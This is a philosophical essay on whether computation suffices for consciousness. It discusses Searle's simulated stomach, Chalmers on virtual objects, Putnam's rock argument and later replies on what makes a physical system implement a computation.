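Ned Block (2025), in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, separates the computations in a brain from the mechanisms that carry them out, which he calls subcomputational. An AND gate, whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, performs the same computation whether its mechanism uses electric current or water in pipes. Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanism. He points out that this would change which creatures we should regard as likely candidates for consciousness. A sophisticated computer program might resemble us in its computations, while a simple animal resembles us in its mechanisms, so evidence that favours one often counts against the other. On this view, a simulation lacks something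 material even if it performs every computation the brain does.

Ulysse Klatzmann and Doerig argue in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that nobody could ever test such a view. As with Joe, a person with a chip in place of brain tissue would give the same reports whether or not the experience had changed. They add that the problem is becoming practical, since researchers have already stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes, and the patient reported simple visual experiences. The implant is a weak example, though, because the electrodes pass current into living neurons. Someone who agrees with Block can say that the patient's own cortex produced the experience and that the biological mechanism was still present.

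Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) propose a compromise called biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes but deny that it computes as digital machines do. Brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous quantities, such as voltages and chemical gradients. Brain processes at different scales also depend on one another, which Milinkovic and Aru think is partly a way to save energy. On this view, a digital simulation would lack the right kind of computation.

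Digital computers can approximate continuous quantities very closely. A neuron's voltage varies over a range of roughly 100 millivolts, and a 16-bit number can divide that range into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts each, far smaller than the random fluctuations in a real neuron. In a chaotic system even errors this small can grow, so the simulated brain might soon behave differently from the original. But Klatzmann and Doerig point out that weather models have the same problem and still capture how storms form, how large they become and how fast they move. A defender of biological computationalism would have to show that consciousness depends on a feature of continuous processes that these approximations miss. Experiments might find that feature if it affected behaviour, but otherwise the view would be as hard to test as Block's.

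### Which objections leave the mind computational?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* sorts fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithms or its physical implementation. It also separates objections to computationalism from objections to conscious digital machines, since a person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks consciousness is an analogue computation is a computationalist in a broad sense but can deny that any digital computer is conscious. Someone else might reject computationalism and still think a digital machine with the right hardware could be conscious.

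The classification places integrated information theory under physical implementation, the group of objections that most clearly reject computationalism. This group also includes the claim that biology is fundamental, which is close to the view Seth prefers. Neither is compatible with even a broad computational account of consciousness, although Seth allows that other aspects of the mind might be computational. Block likewise proposes that the brain's computations could explain our behavior but not be enough to explain our feelings.

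Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism is harder to place because its two main claims belong to different levels. The requirement for analogue processing concerns algorithms, and many objections at that level are compatible with at least the spirit of computationalism. The claim that processes inside cells can't be separated from those in whole networks concerns physical implementation. But Milinkovic and Aru treat what the brain does as computation throughout, so their view is compatible with a computational mind in the broad sense. Seth describes a similar possibility, that consciousness is a computation only living systems can carry out, but finds it less appealing than his own view.

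If Milinkovic and Aru are right, the stomach objection is correct that a brain simulated on a digital computer would not be conscious, but for the wrong reason. The simulated brain would lack consciousness because it was doing the wrong sort of computation, whereas a simulated stomach fails to digest because it does nothing to any food. An analogue machine that did the right sort of computation might be conscious without being alive.

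### What would count as evidence

The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it remain conscious. Integrated information theorists explain this by its wiring, which is largely made up of parallel circuits with little influence on one another. Since the cerebellum's cells are as alive as any others in the brain, this is good evidence that living tissue isn't sufficient for consciousness and that organisation matters. Seth can agree, because he claims only that life is necessary. A computationalist can also agree, on the grounds that the cerebellum doesn't carry out the right computation.

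More direct tests have had mixed results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment that supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory had helped to design. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. As integrated information theorists had predicted, areas towards the back of the brain carried information about an image for as long as it was in view. But the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation between those areas that the theorists had also predicted. Some predictions of global workspace theory failed too. For example, there was generally no burst of activity when an image disappeared.

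Even a full success would have been little evidence about computers, because a computationalist could accept that the back of the brain matters and attribute this to what it computes. Integrated information theory also predicts that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, so disabling them should change the experience even if no other neuron fires differently. This prediction looks more distinctive, but a computationalist might expect the same change, because implementing a computation also depends on what the parts would have done with other inputs. Moreover, a subject could report the change only if disabling the silent neurons affected the activity that produces the report. The best case for the theory would probably be indirect. The theory would have to explain details of human experience, such as why space seems extended, much better than computational theories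 do.

Klatzmann and Doerig say biological naturalists have to show both that some feature is unique to biology and that consciousness comes and goes with it. They think nobody has yet shown both for the same feature. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but haven't shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way.

Seth mentions the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. If changes in mitochondria predicted the loss of consciousness better than changes in neural signalling did, that would support the idea that metabolism matters for consciousness. Researchers can also measure whether adding chemical detail to a model of neural activity improves its predictions of later activity. An improvement would support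 Seth's claim that the brain's levels are inseparable, although a computationalist could still answer that chemistry can be computed. The claim would look doubtful if the added detail never improved the predictions.

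## The stomach inside a simulated world

Searle's example pairs a real pizza with a simulated stomach, so neither can affect the other. Suppose instead that the stomach belongs to a woman in a simulated world who eats a simulated pizza, and that the program tracks every particle in her body and surroundings. Simulated pepsin cuts the simulated protein, the pieces pass into her blood, and she has enough energy to climb the stairs. If the programmers delete her enzymes, she loses weight. No real peptide bond breaks, but the process does everything for her body that digestion does for ours, which raises the question of whether her stomach digests.

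### Who gets wet?

Philosophers first discussed this sort of case using hurricanes. Dennett's book *Brainstorms* includes the point that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. It also reprints his paper *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978). There he wrote that people who claimed to know in advance what computers could never do had an embarrassing record, but he warned that materialists who took comfort from that record risked basing their own view on a confusion.

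In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), three students argue about whether a simulated hurricane could be real. Chris, a physics student, says it can't be, because its winds don't tear up the computer's memory and its rain doesn't flood the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground, who would experience the wind and rain just as we do. An outsider would need "computational glasses" to find the damage, which consists of broken links and changed values in memory. Sandy thinks looking for broken wires confuses the simulation with the machine running it, since real hurricanes don't tear apart the laws of physics either.

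Chris objects that anything could be called a hurricane if one looked at it the right way. Sandy replies that we already recognise hurricanes by their pattern and effects, and that scientists already stretch such words, for example by calling tremors on neutron stars starquakes. Pat, a biology student, still objects that a radio operator who decodes a Morse message finds a real person at the other end, while someone who decodes the computer's memory finds only a representation of a storm that doesn't exist.

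Sandy is right that Chris hasn't said who is supposed to get wet. The simulated storm doesn't wet us, but it might wet the simulated people. However, Sandy also says these people experience the rain, which Searle would deny. The same links would break and the same values would change even if the simulated bodies had no experiences, so the drenched people can't be evidence that simulated minds are minds.

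Sandy also argues that because thinking goes on in billions of physically different brains, it must be a pattern that could occur in some other medium. But the evidence for this, like Putnam's comparison of octopuses and mammals, comes only from living brains.

In Kanai and Ma's example, simulated water doesn't wet the computer, but within the simulation it may dissolve virtual salt or make a virtual body float. They conclude that we have to say which domain of causes and effects we are talking about. Floating and dissolving don't depend on anybody's experience, so Searle could accept this conclusion about water, and about digestion, without conceding anything about minds.

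### Virtual hair and virtual digestion

Chalmers has given the most detailed account of what is real in a simulated world. In the film *The Matrix*, people spend their lives connected to a computer simulation while their bodies float in pods. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that most of their beliefs are still true. For example, the hero, Neo, believes that he has hair, although his body in the pod is bald. On Chalmers's account, Neo's belief is true because his word "hair" has always referred to virtual hair, which consists of bits in the computer, and he has virtual hair.

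The argument starts from the possibility that a computation underlies the particles of our own world. If physicists discovered such a computation, tables would still exist, just as they did after the discovery of atoms. Any program that tracks every particle in a world has enough causal structure to be a computation of this kind. It wouldn't matter what carried out the computation, or whether somebody had designed it as a simulation. So people in a lifelong simulation are surrounded by real physical things whose underlying nature is computational.

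In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) holds that virtual objects are real digital objects, a view he calls virtual digitalism. The opposing view, virtual fictionalism, says that they are fictional. On his view, the woman's pizza is a data structure, a pattern of stored values in the computer's memory. It has effects, because changing those values changes what the program does next.

Something can be a real object without being a real pizza. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers asks five questions in his book *Reality+* about whether something is real: whether it exists, has causal powers, is independent of our minds, is as it seems, and is a genuine thing of its kind. The woman's pizza does well on the first three, and for her it may also be as it seems. The difficulty is whether it is a genuine pizza.

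Some virtual things count as genuine. Chalmers said in Disegno's *Design for the Real World ᵥ* that "an e-book is a genuine book", and he says the same of a virtual calculator that calculates. Both keep the organisation that makes something a book or a calculator. But he denies that virtual hands are hands, at least as people outside the simulation use the word. If we turned out to be in a simulation, our hands would be made of bits but would still be what we have always meant by "hands".

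Digestion belongs in the same category as hands and hair. When we say that a stomach digests, we mean that it breaks down food, and the computer contains no food. If the simulated woman means anything by "digest", she means what virtual stomachs do to virtual food. So she is right to say that her stomach is digesting, and we are right to say that it isn't, because the word means something different when she uses it.

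The meaning of the word also depends on the speaker's history. Chalmers considers a woman whose captors connected her to a simulation yesterday and who now believes she is in Las Vegas. Her belief is false because she learned the name in the outside world, and it still refers to the city there. If she eats a virtual pizza and thinks she is digesting it, she is also wrong, although someone who has always lived in the simulation could think the same thing and be right.

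### Does anybody have to live there?

Chalmers also requires the simulation to be connected to somebody's experiences in the right way, which makes his account much less useful to computationalists. Without that connection, he says, it is "simply a simulation". *The Matrix* meets this condition because the people in it have biological brains outside the simulation. The simulated woman has no such brain, so whether anyone experiences her world depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers stays neutral about that in the essay.

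On this account, we would need to know that somebody in the simulated world has experiences before we could say that anything there is more than a simulation of digestion. A computationalist therefore can't start by showing that a simulated person's stomach really digests, by the standards of that world, and then argue from this that the person's brain really feels.

A computationalist could drop the condition and say that structure alone is enough. Chalmers relies more heavily on structure in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply to critics. He argues that physical theories describe only structure, so that photons, for instance, are whatever plays the role of photons. He treats space similarly. This matters for digestion because an enzyme has to be next to a protein chain to cut it, while the numbers that represent them in a computer's memory needn't be next to each other.

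The philosopher Christopher Peacocke offered a counterexample in which he imagined a flat world of sounds, where each sound affects only others close to it in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role that distance plays for us, but a high note and a low note aren't far apart in space. In the same way, a program might let two stored values interact only when it labels them as neighbours, but this wouldn't put the enzyme next to the protein.

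Chalmers answered that if we found out that pitch had always caused our experiences of a third dimension, we would say that we had learned what that dimension was made of. He thought the case was less clear if pitch played no part in anyone's perception of space. So even in this later account, the case for calling the simulated world spatial is strongest when somebody perceives it.

Even if structure is enough for digestion, it doesn't follow that it is enough for feeling. Chalmers says in the same reply that he is a structuralist "about the physical world but not about consciousness". He was answering Grace Helton, who worries about simulations in which only one person has a mind. At a dinner party in such a world, all the guests would digest their pizza in the same sense, but only one could enjoy it. Chalmers doubts that the laws of nature allow a guest who functions just like a conscious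 person but feels nothing. His account of virtual tables and stomachs doesn't provide reasons for that doubt, so they have to come from elsewhere, such as the argument about replacing neurons.

### Props

Critics of Chalmers's realism would object to an earlier step in his argument. Juul (2019) argues in *Virtual Reality* that virtual objects are fictional, much like theatre props, because their designers always choose which features of the original to include. In a video game, eating a pizza might add 20 points to a character's health. The game has no protein, acid or intestine, so it would be odd to say the character had digested anything. The points are real data that affect what the character can do, but they stand in for a meal much as a painted cardboard pizza does on stage.

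This seems right about games. It is less convincing about a world in which the program follows every particle, because the designers of that world haven't left out the protein. Champagne (2024) objects that Chalmers's case depends on imagining perfect and permanent simulations, which are very different from the virtual reality people actually use. That is a good reason not to apply Chalmers's conclusions to current virtual reality. But Searle said his own argument would hold for a simulation of every sub-atomic particle, so it is fair to imagine one when replying to him.

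Terry Horgan rejects even the perfect case. He thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat attributes those properties to things that lack them. If he is right, nothing in the woman's world has a location, and her stomach doesn't digest in any sense. Chalmers replies that physics has shown that space isn't quite as we experience it, but it is still true that some people are over six feet tall.

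A computationalist doesn't need to show that the woman's digestion is real. A fictionalist can call her digestion a fiction and still accept that her thoughts are real, just as someone can do a real sum while playing a fictional shopkeeper. Someone who agrees with Chalmers about virtual digestion can still deny that she thinks or feels anything.

### What can leave the simulation

Even if the woman's digestion is real by the standards of her world, it can't feed anyone in ours, though her answers to our questions could be useful to us. A post on Conscious Entities (2014), a blog about consciousness, endorses a similar distinction, which it finds in an argument by O'Brien. Simulation doesn't produce physical realities, but it does seem to work for abstract things. A simulated flight doesn't get anybody to Paris, but a simulated mathematician could give us a proof.

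Suppose the woman composes a tune. The program stores each note as a pitch and a length, such as 440 hertz for half a second and then 494 hertz for a quarter. A loudspeaker attached to the computer plays the notes, and people in the room hear her tune. The vibrating air is in our world, and the loudspeaker supplies the energy. But a tune is a pattern of pitches and lengths, and the simulation produced that pattern.

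Nutrients are different because the simulation would determine only how much to release, even if an engineer connected the computer to a tank of amino acids like the one that stood in for a working gut. Her food can't supply us with energy either. The pizza might contain 1,000 simulated kilocalories, but the computer would use about the same amount of electricity whether she starved or feasted, and all of it would come from our power stations.

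The electricity also matters for Seth's view that consciousness depends on life. In the simulation, the woman's metabolism keeps her alive. But if she starved to death, the computer could keep storing the numbers for her body indefinitely, and if someone cut the power during dinner, the simulation would stop no matter how much she had eaten. A simulated body would therefore not give a simulated brain what Seth thinks it lacks.

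A simulated world might satisfy critics who want a mind to have a body for other reasons. Kanai and Ma accept that consciousness may depend on the whole system of brain, body and surroundings. A simulation would then have to realise the organisation of all three, so a simulated world with stairs and pizzas would be a better candidate than a simulated brain on its own.

The simulated woman's mind can produce things that leave the simulation, such as a proof, a joke or some good advice. This doesn't show that minds belong with tunes and stomachs with pizzas, because her enjoyment of the pizza isn't one of those things. Enjoyment doesn't pass from one person to another in ordinary life either. If you eat with a friend, you may see her smile and hear her praise the cook, but you don't receive her pleasure. So we can't infer whether the simulated woman feels pleasure from the fact that her jokes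 reach us and no pleasure does.

A simulated stomach also produces something that can leave the simulation. Doctors can learn from the Johns Hopkins model how fast a weakened stomach would empty, and this information is as useful outside the computer as a proof would be. Patterns but not materials can leave a simulation, whether it simulates a mind or a stomach. A computationalist would already have to know that an experience is a pattern to use this distinction against Searle.

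### A burnt tongue on a train

Searle could accept everything Chalmers says about virtual digestion and adjust his argument to say that the simulated brain has only simulated pain, just as the simulated stomach digests only simulated food. A computationalist might accept this too, and add that the pain is real relative to the simulation and needn't be real in any other sense.

Neither of them should be satisfied, because pain doesn't seem to be relative in this way. A cup of coffee on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and travelling at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. But if a passenger burns her tongue on the coffee, she is in pain whether we describe her relative to the train or to the platform.

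Suppose the simulated woman has appendicitis and the programmers are watching. If she feels something, then someone is suffering, and the programmers ought to say so in their own language and do something about it. They can't excuse themselves by saying that it isn't pain in their world. If she feels nothing, then "pain relative to the simulation" means only that some state of hers makes her clutch her side and call a doctor, and Searle would agree that she has such a state.

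Chalmers recognises that some words keep their meaning when we apply them to life inside a simulation. He thinks we can say, in our own language, that a person connected to a simulation performs actions and has friends, provided the friends have minds. "Pain" should keep its meaning at least as firmly. The woman who was connected yesterday is wrong to think she is digesting a pizza, and her neighbour, who has been connected for many years, is right, but if both have heartburn, both are in pain. Chalmers has also written that suffering in virtual reality is as real as suffering in physical reality. That is easy to accept about these two women, who have biological brains, but it leaves open whether someone with no brain outside the computer suffers at all.

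One could deny that there is always a fact about whether a state is painful. Dennett concluded in his 1978 paper that our ordinary idea of pain has inconsistent requirements, so no computer could meet them all. If he was right, neither could anything else, including us. There might then be no clear answer to whether the woman is in pain, but this would be just as true for her as for the programmers, so her pain wouldn't be real at one level and unreal at another.

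### Bostrom's assumption

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument may seem to offer independent support for conscious simulations. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. If we might well be simulated, and we are obviously conscious, it seems that simulated people can be conscious.

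But Bostrom needs simulated people to be conscious before he can count them. Suppose that the descendants of one original population run 1,000 complete simulations of its history. If the simulated people are conscious, 1,000 out of every 1,001 people with experiences like ours are simulated. If they aren't, no one with experiences is simulated, however many simulations are run. Bostrom explicitly assumed substrate independence, and he thought his argument needed only the claim that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Searle and Seth deny that such a computer would be conscious, so the argument can't be used against them.

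Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that we may be able to live in a simulation only as brains in vats if either of two theories of consciousness is true. Panpsychism holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and panqualityism holds that matter has the qualities we find in experience even where nobody experiences them. A brain in a vat can enjoy a virtual pizza, but it is living tissue and still needs real nutrients.

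## Searle's wall and whether computing is a physical fact

Chalmers holds that the simulated woman's pizza is a data structure, and computationalists hold that her mind would consist in the running of a program. Both assume that a computer runs its program regardless of what anybody thinks about it. Searle came to deny this. If he is right, a machine computes only in the way that a stone is a doorstop, because somebody uses it as one. A real stomach can't consist of something that exists only in how people treat other things. Presumably a mind can't either, since there would already have to be minds to do the treating.

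### A wall that runs WordStar

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) asks what fact about a brain could make it a computer. Inside a computer there are voltages, which engineers have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s, and other physical differences would work as well. Defenders of computationalism had cheerfully pointed out that a computer could be built out of cats, mice and cheese, or out of trained pigeons. Searle thought this should have worried them. A carburettor can't be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Pigeons can make up a computer only because a computer needn't produce any particular effect, as long as we can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

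He illustrated the consequence with the wall behind him. A wall contains an enormous number of moving molecules, and Searle claimed that some pattern in their movements has the same form as the steps of WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. By the usual definition of computation, then, the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

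Searle suspected that a tighter definition of computing could exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. But he thought this wouldn't help, because computing is relative to an observer in the way that being a chair is. A natural object may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until somebody uses it or regards it that way. He considered this a separate argument from the Chinese Room, which assumed that computers have syntax and denied only that syntax is enough for meaning. So even if walls don't run WordStar, we still have to ask whether anything runs a program without an observer.

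### A rock that runs any program you like

In 1967 Putnam proposed that pain is a state in a machine table, but he later rejected the idea. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is an object that outside influences can reach, and a finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

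The trick is easy to do by hand. Kanai and Ma's device, which stores two bits $x$ and $y$ and receives an input $u$, will serve as the program. Its rule is

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u,$$

where the dashes mark the next values and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two things it joins is 1. Writing the state as $x$ followed by $y$, the whole rule is:

| Present state | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
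|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |

If the device starts at 00 and the input is always 1, it passes through 00, 01, 11 and 10.

Suppose a rock is left in the sun and its temperature, read once a minute, is 14.1, 14.3, 14.6 and then 15.0 degrees. Suppose also that a codebook says 14.1 means 00, 14.3 means 01, 14.6 means 11 and 15.0 means 10. At each reading, the rock's temperature stands for the device's state at that step, so by this codebook the rock has run the program. By a different codebook, in which the same temperatures mean 3, 2, 1 and 0, the rock has counted down from 3.

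For a program that returns to an earlier state, the codebook only has to give several temperatures the same meaning. If the device starts at 10 and the input is always 0, it alternates between 10 and 01, so "14.1 or 14.6" has to mean 10 and "14.3 or 15.0" has to mean 01. This works as long as the rock is never in exactly the same condition twice. Putnam used an object's complete physical state rather than its temperature, and he argued that ordinary objects never repeat a complete state because changing signals from outside, such as light and gravity, keep reaching them.

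This proof covers automata without inputs or outputs. For automata that have them, Putnam conceded that an object must have the right inputs and outputs, but he thought its internal workings could then be anything. That would still be a serious problem for computationalism, because its defenders want to distinguish a conscious system from one that merely behaves like it. They can't do so if every system with the right behaviour runs every program that produces that behaviour.

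### What the rock would have done in the shade

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that Putnam's proof covers only what the rock did, while implementing the device requires that the rock would make the right move from any state with any input. The rock always went from the state labelled 01 to the state labelled 11, but only because it was in the first state just once. It made only three of the eight moves in the table.

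Suppose sunshine counts as an input of 1 and shade as 0, and a cloud had arrived when the rock was at 14.3 degrees, or 01. The device would have gone to 10, which is 15.0 degrees in the codebook. A rock in the shade doesn't warm by 0.7 degrees in a minute. We could add an entry saying that whatever temperature the shaded rock reached also means 10, but we would first have to work out that temperature, and then do the same for every other possible sequence of sun and cloud.

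Chalmers saw that this requirement isn't enough by itself. An object could have just a clock, which never repeats a state, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. The dial settings can stand for different starting states of an automaton, and the clock's readings can stand for the steps that follow from each. A codebook for this object covers histories that never happened, so even this simple object meets the stronger requirement for any automaton without inputs.

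He therefore also required the automaton's states to have components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. In the two-bit device, one part must carry $x$ and another $y$. If the north half of the rock carries $x$ and the south half $y$, then heating only the south half should change the north half a minute later exactly as the table requires, whatever else is going on. Nothing in the rock makes this happen. The requirement quickly becomes severe with more components, since a device with 100 two-valued parts has about $10^{30}$ possible states, and each must lead to the right successor for every input. For Chalmers, then, implementing a given automaton is a very strong constraint on a physical system, and a rock has no realistic chance of meeting it by luck.

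### Why should the unused moves matter?

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) made a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through with a particular input. The rock did this with its four temperatures. Bishop then asked why state changes that a system never makes should affect what it feels.

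Bishop's argument changes a system gradually, as Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument does. It starts with a supposedly conscious robot whose inputs for the next ten minutes are already fixed. Engineers remove, one by one, the transitions between states that it won't need. The robot still goes through the same states and behaves the same way, so it would be odd if its experience faded. By the end it can go through only one fixed sequence of states, and Bishop says any rock does the same. If computation were sufficient for consciousness, everything would therefore contain little minds, which he calls pixies. He finds this absurd and concludes that computation isn't sufficient.

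The last step of the argument is weaker than the rest. The stripped robot still has separate parts for its separate states, and each state still causes the next. The rock has neither, except according to a codebook that somebody wrote to fit it. Someone could therefore accept that the stripped robot is conscious without accepting that the rock is. But the first part of the argument is a real difficulty for Chalmers. He thinks that both experience and computation depend on what a system would do with other inputs, but he also finds it incredible that a rational subject's experience could fade without the subject noticing. Given the robot, he seems to have to give up one of these views. He could reply that removing unused moves changes the robot's causal organisation, just as removing a beam weakens a bridge even if no lorry crosses it. But it is much harder to see why removing an unused move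 would affect an experience such as a headache than why removing the beam weakens the bridge.

Tim Maudlin raised a related problem in 1989 with a machine called Olympia. It goes through the activity of a program with hardly any working structure, like an elaborate music box. Backup machinery sits idle, ready to take over if the input changes. Olympia implements the program only when this backup is connected, even though the backup does nothing either way. Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts only if it helps produce the system's present state. In a working two-bit device, the part that carries $y$ does this at every step, but Olympia's backup never does.

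This gives the right result for the two-bit device, but ordinary programs are harder cases. Many contain instructions for an emergency that never occurs, and these stay unread in memory throughout a run. If these instructions don't count, the program loses some of what it would have done and becomes more like a trace. If they do count, it isn't clear why Olympia's backup shouldn't.

### Who did the sum?

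Scott Aaronson, in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, objected to the codebook. For the rock to multiply 17 by 23, some temperature has to mean 391, but you can write that entry only if you already know the answer. In a calculator's codebook, a high voltage means 1, a low voltage means 0, and the digits are read as binary numbers. This codebook is the same for every calculation, and you can use it without knowing how to multiply.

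Aaronson's own example was the claim that a waterfall plays chess. He argued that this claim is empty unless translating the waterfall's states into moves is easier than playing chess. If the translation program computes the moves itself, it could play just as well without the waterfall.

This explains well why a rock is useless as a calculator. It is less clearly relevant to consciousness, because what a system feels does not seem to depend on how easily someone else can read it. Aaronson later discussed a case involving methods for computing with encrypted data without decrypting them. Using these methods, a computer could in principle run a brain simulation whose stored numbers look random to anyone without the key. The key is short, and reading the simulation with it is far easier than running one, so the computation happens in the computer rather than in the decoding. But it would be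 strange if the simulated person's feelings depended on whether a copy of the key existed somewhere.

Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) defines computation without mentioning readers. A physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of changing certain states into others according to a rule that concerns only differences between the states, not the material that carries them. A calculator with a faulty gate that displays 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned, but the rock has not if it reaches 14.8 degrees instead of 15.0, and a defender of Putnam would simply change the codebook. The wall's function is to hold up the roof, not to run WordStar.

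Searle would say that functions need observers too. This objection has some force for calculators, whose makers decided what they were for. But on Piccinini's view, a part of an organism, such as the brain, has its function because of what it does for the organism, and nobody has to assign it. His account therefore supports the claim that brains compute better than the claim that a simulated brain computes independently of its makers. It also leaves open whether computing is enough for consciousness.

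### A loop, a line and a list

Kanai and Ma require that the states be the system's own, without relying on functions or users. They set several conditions on how we group a system's physical states. Physical processes within the system must carry it from one group to another. Interfering with the system must change its later states in a regular way. Renaming the groups must make no difference, and the present group, together with the input and any interference, must determine the next group. The rock's codebook fails at least two of these conditions. Warming the rock by an extra tenth of a degree takes it to a temperature with no entry in the codebook, so interference doesn't change the coded states in a regular way. And the group "14.1 or 14.6" doesn't determine the next group, since we can't predict from it what the rock will do in the shade.

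They use the two-bit device to compare machines that all produce the right outputs. The first machine stores $x$ and $y in separate registers and repeatedly overwrites them according to the rule. Starting at 00 with inputs of 1, it outputs 0, 0, 1 and 1 as the first four values of $x$. If an engineer holds the $y$ register at 0 from the second step onwards, the outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 0, since each new $x$ copies the old $y$. The original device would respond the same way, so this machine passes.

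The second machine lays the same calculation out in a line without feedback, like the unfolded pulse counter, with a new pair of components for every step. Signals pass from $x_0$ and $y_0$ to $x_1$ and $y_1$, then to $x_2$ and $y_2$. This machine also outputs 0, 0, 1 and 1. But if the engineer fixes $y_1$ at 0, the outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 1. The third output changes because $x_2$ copies $y_1$, but the fourth stays at 1 because $x_3$ copies $y_2$, a different component. To keep the output at 0, she would have to fix every later $y$ too. No single part of this machine is $y$ throughout the run, so it fails to match any structure that includes a lasting $y$.

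The third machine, the table of stored outputs, needs 1,024 rows for ten inputs. It fails too, because it has no $y$ for the engineer to hold at 0 and changing a row affects only that row's sequence. A recording of one run, like the video of the forecast maps, does even worse.

Real computers can pass this test, even though modern processors often move a variable to a different physical register when they update it, somewhat like the line of components. The processor records where the variable is and uses that record to find it. The processor itself therefore tracks the current $y$, whereas in the line only the engineer knows that $y_1$ and $y_2$ belong together.

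Machines that behave identically can differ in their computational structure, and an engineer can find the difference by interfering with them, whether or not a lasting $y$ matters for consciousness. This answers Putnam's claim that anything could be going on inside, and much of Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer.

### One computation or several?

The replies rule out the rock, but they still allow a system to implement more than one program. The philosopher Oron Shagrir illustrates this with gates that have three voltage levels. Suppose a gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we count low as 0 and medium and high as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same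 gate computes OR. Both groupings work for every combination of inputs, and the gate would respond correctly to interference under either one.

Kanai and Ma admit that their conditions can allow several groupings at different levels of detail, and leave open how to choose between them. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, adds that besides deciding what the states mean, we have to decide which features are inputs and outputs, and where the system ends. He imagines a blind user who types a maths question into a laptop. The laptop displays a further question, and a robot reads the screen and speaks the final answer. For this user, the algorithm runs in the laptop and the robot together, while for somebody watching the screen it ends at the laptop. Percy argues that there is no physical basis for choosing between these boundaries, because causes and effects run straight through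 both.

With laptops we can let the user decide, but Percy points out that this doesn't work for consciousness, because I could then change whether you are conscious by taking a different view of you. If the observer's own consciousness also depended on an observer, there would be an infinite regress. He thinks computationalists are under pressure to give up one of three attractions of their theory: that the computation has real effects, that the material doesn't matter, or that only a modest number of things are conscious. He thinks some sufficiently complex algorithm might avoid the problem, but that no existing theory has specified one.

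A physical system can carry out several computations without carrying out every one an observer might assign to it. A brick has a weight, a length and a temperature, whichever we choose to measure. Likewise, the three-level gate computes both AND and OR, but it doesn't run WordStar. A computationalist can say that a system is conscious if any of the computations it really carries out is the right one.

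The drawback is that we may find more minds than we expected. If the right organisation occurs in a brain both at the level of neurons and at some coarser level, there might be two experiences where we thought there was one. Integrated information theory avoids this by allowing only one level to count, but Kanai and Ma have no such rule and accept that a system could have experiences at more than one level. The lack of a rule is a serious gap in computationalism as a theory of which things are conscious. But the gap would remain even if all the computations were physical facts, so it isn't evidence that computing is relative to an observer.

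### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) thinks that computation still depends on an observer to define its symbols. A voltage in a circuit can vary continuously. To describe the circuit as computing, somebody has to sort the voltages into a finite number of groups and treat every voltage in a group as the same symbol, such as 0 or 1. He calls this alphabetization, and whoever does it the mapmaker. He distinguishes alphabetization from a circuit's tendency to settle at certain voltages, which he accepts is purely physical.

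Lerchner argues that the mapmaker has to be conscious because symbols stand for concepts and concepts come from experience. We form the concept of red by seeing many red things and extracting what they have in common. A program that sorts colours into clusters has compressed some data, but without any experience of red it has no concept of it. Lerchner therefore puts physics first, then consciousness, then concepts, then computation. On this view, computationalists can't derive consciousness from computation, however complex, because computation already requires a conscious mapmaker.

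Like Searle, Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program. If he is right, the computational-matter reply also fails, because matter can't consist of computation if there can be no computation until matter exists and somebody experiences it.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with most of this but point out that much of it is old. Alfred Korzybski wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. Luciano Floridi has argued that we can describe any complex system at several levels, each of which leaves something out, though he drew no conclusion about what the system is in itself. Ernst Cassirer distinguished signals, which belong to the physical world, from symbols, which belong to the human world of meaning. Bishop and Nasuto don't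 mention a review of one of Searle's books in The New York Review of Books, which already made the circularity objection that ascribing a program to the brain implies a mind to interpret it, so a program can't explain the mind.

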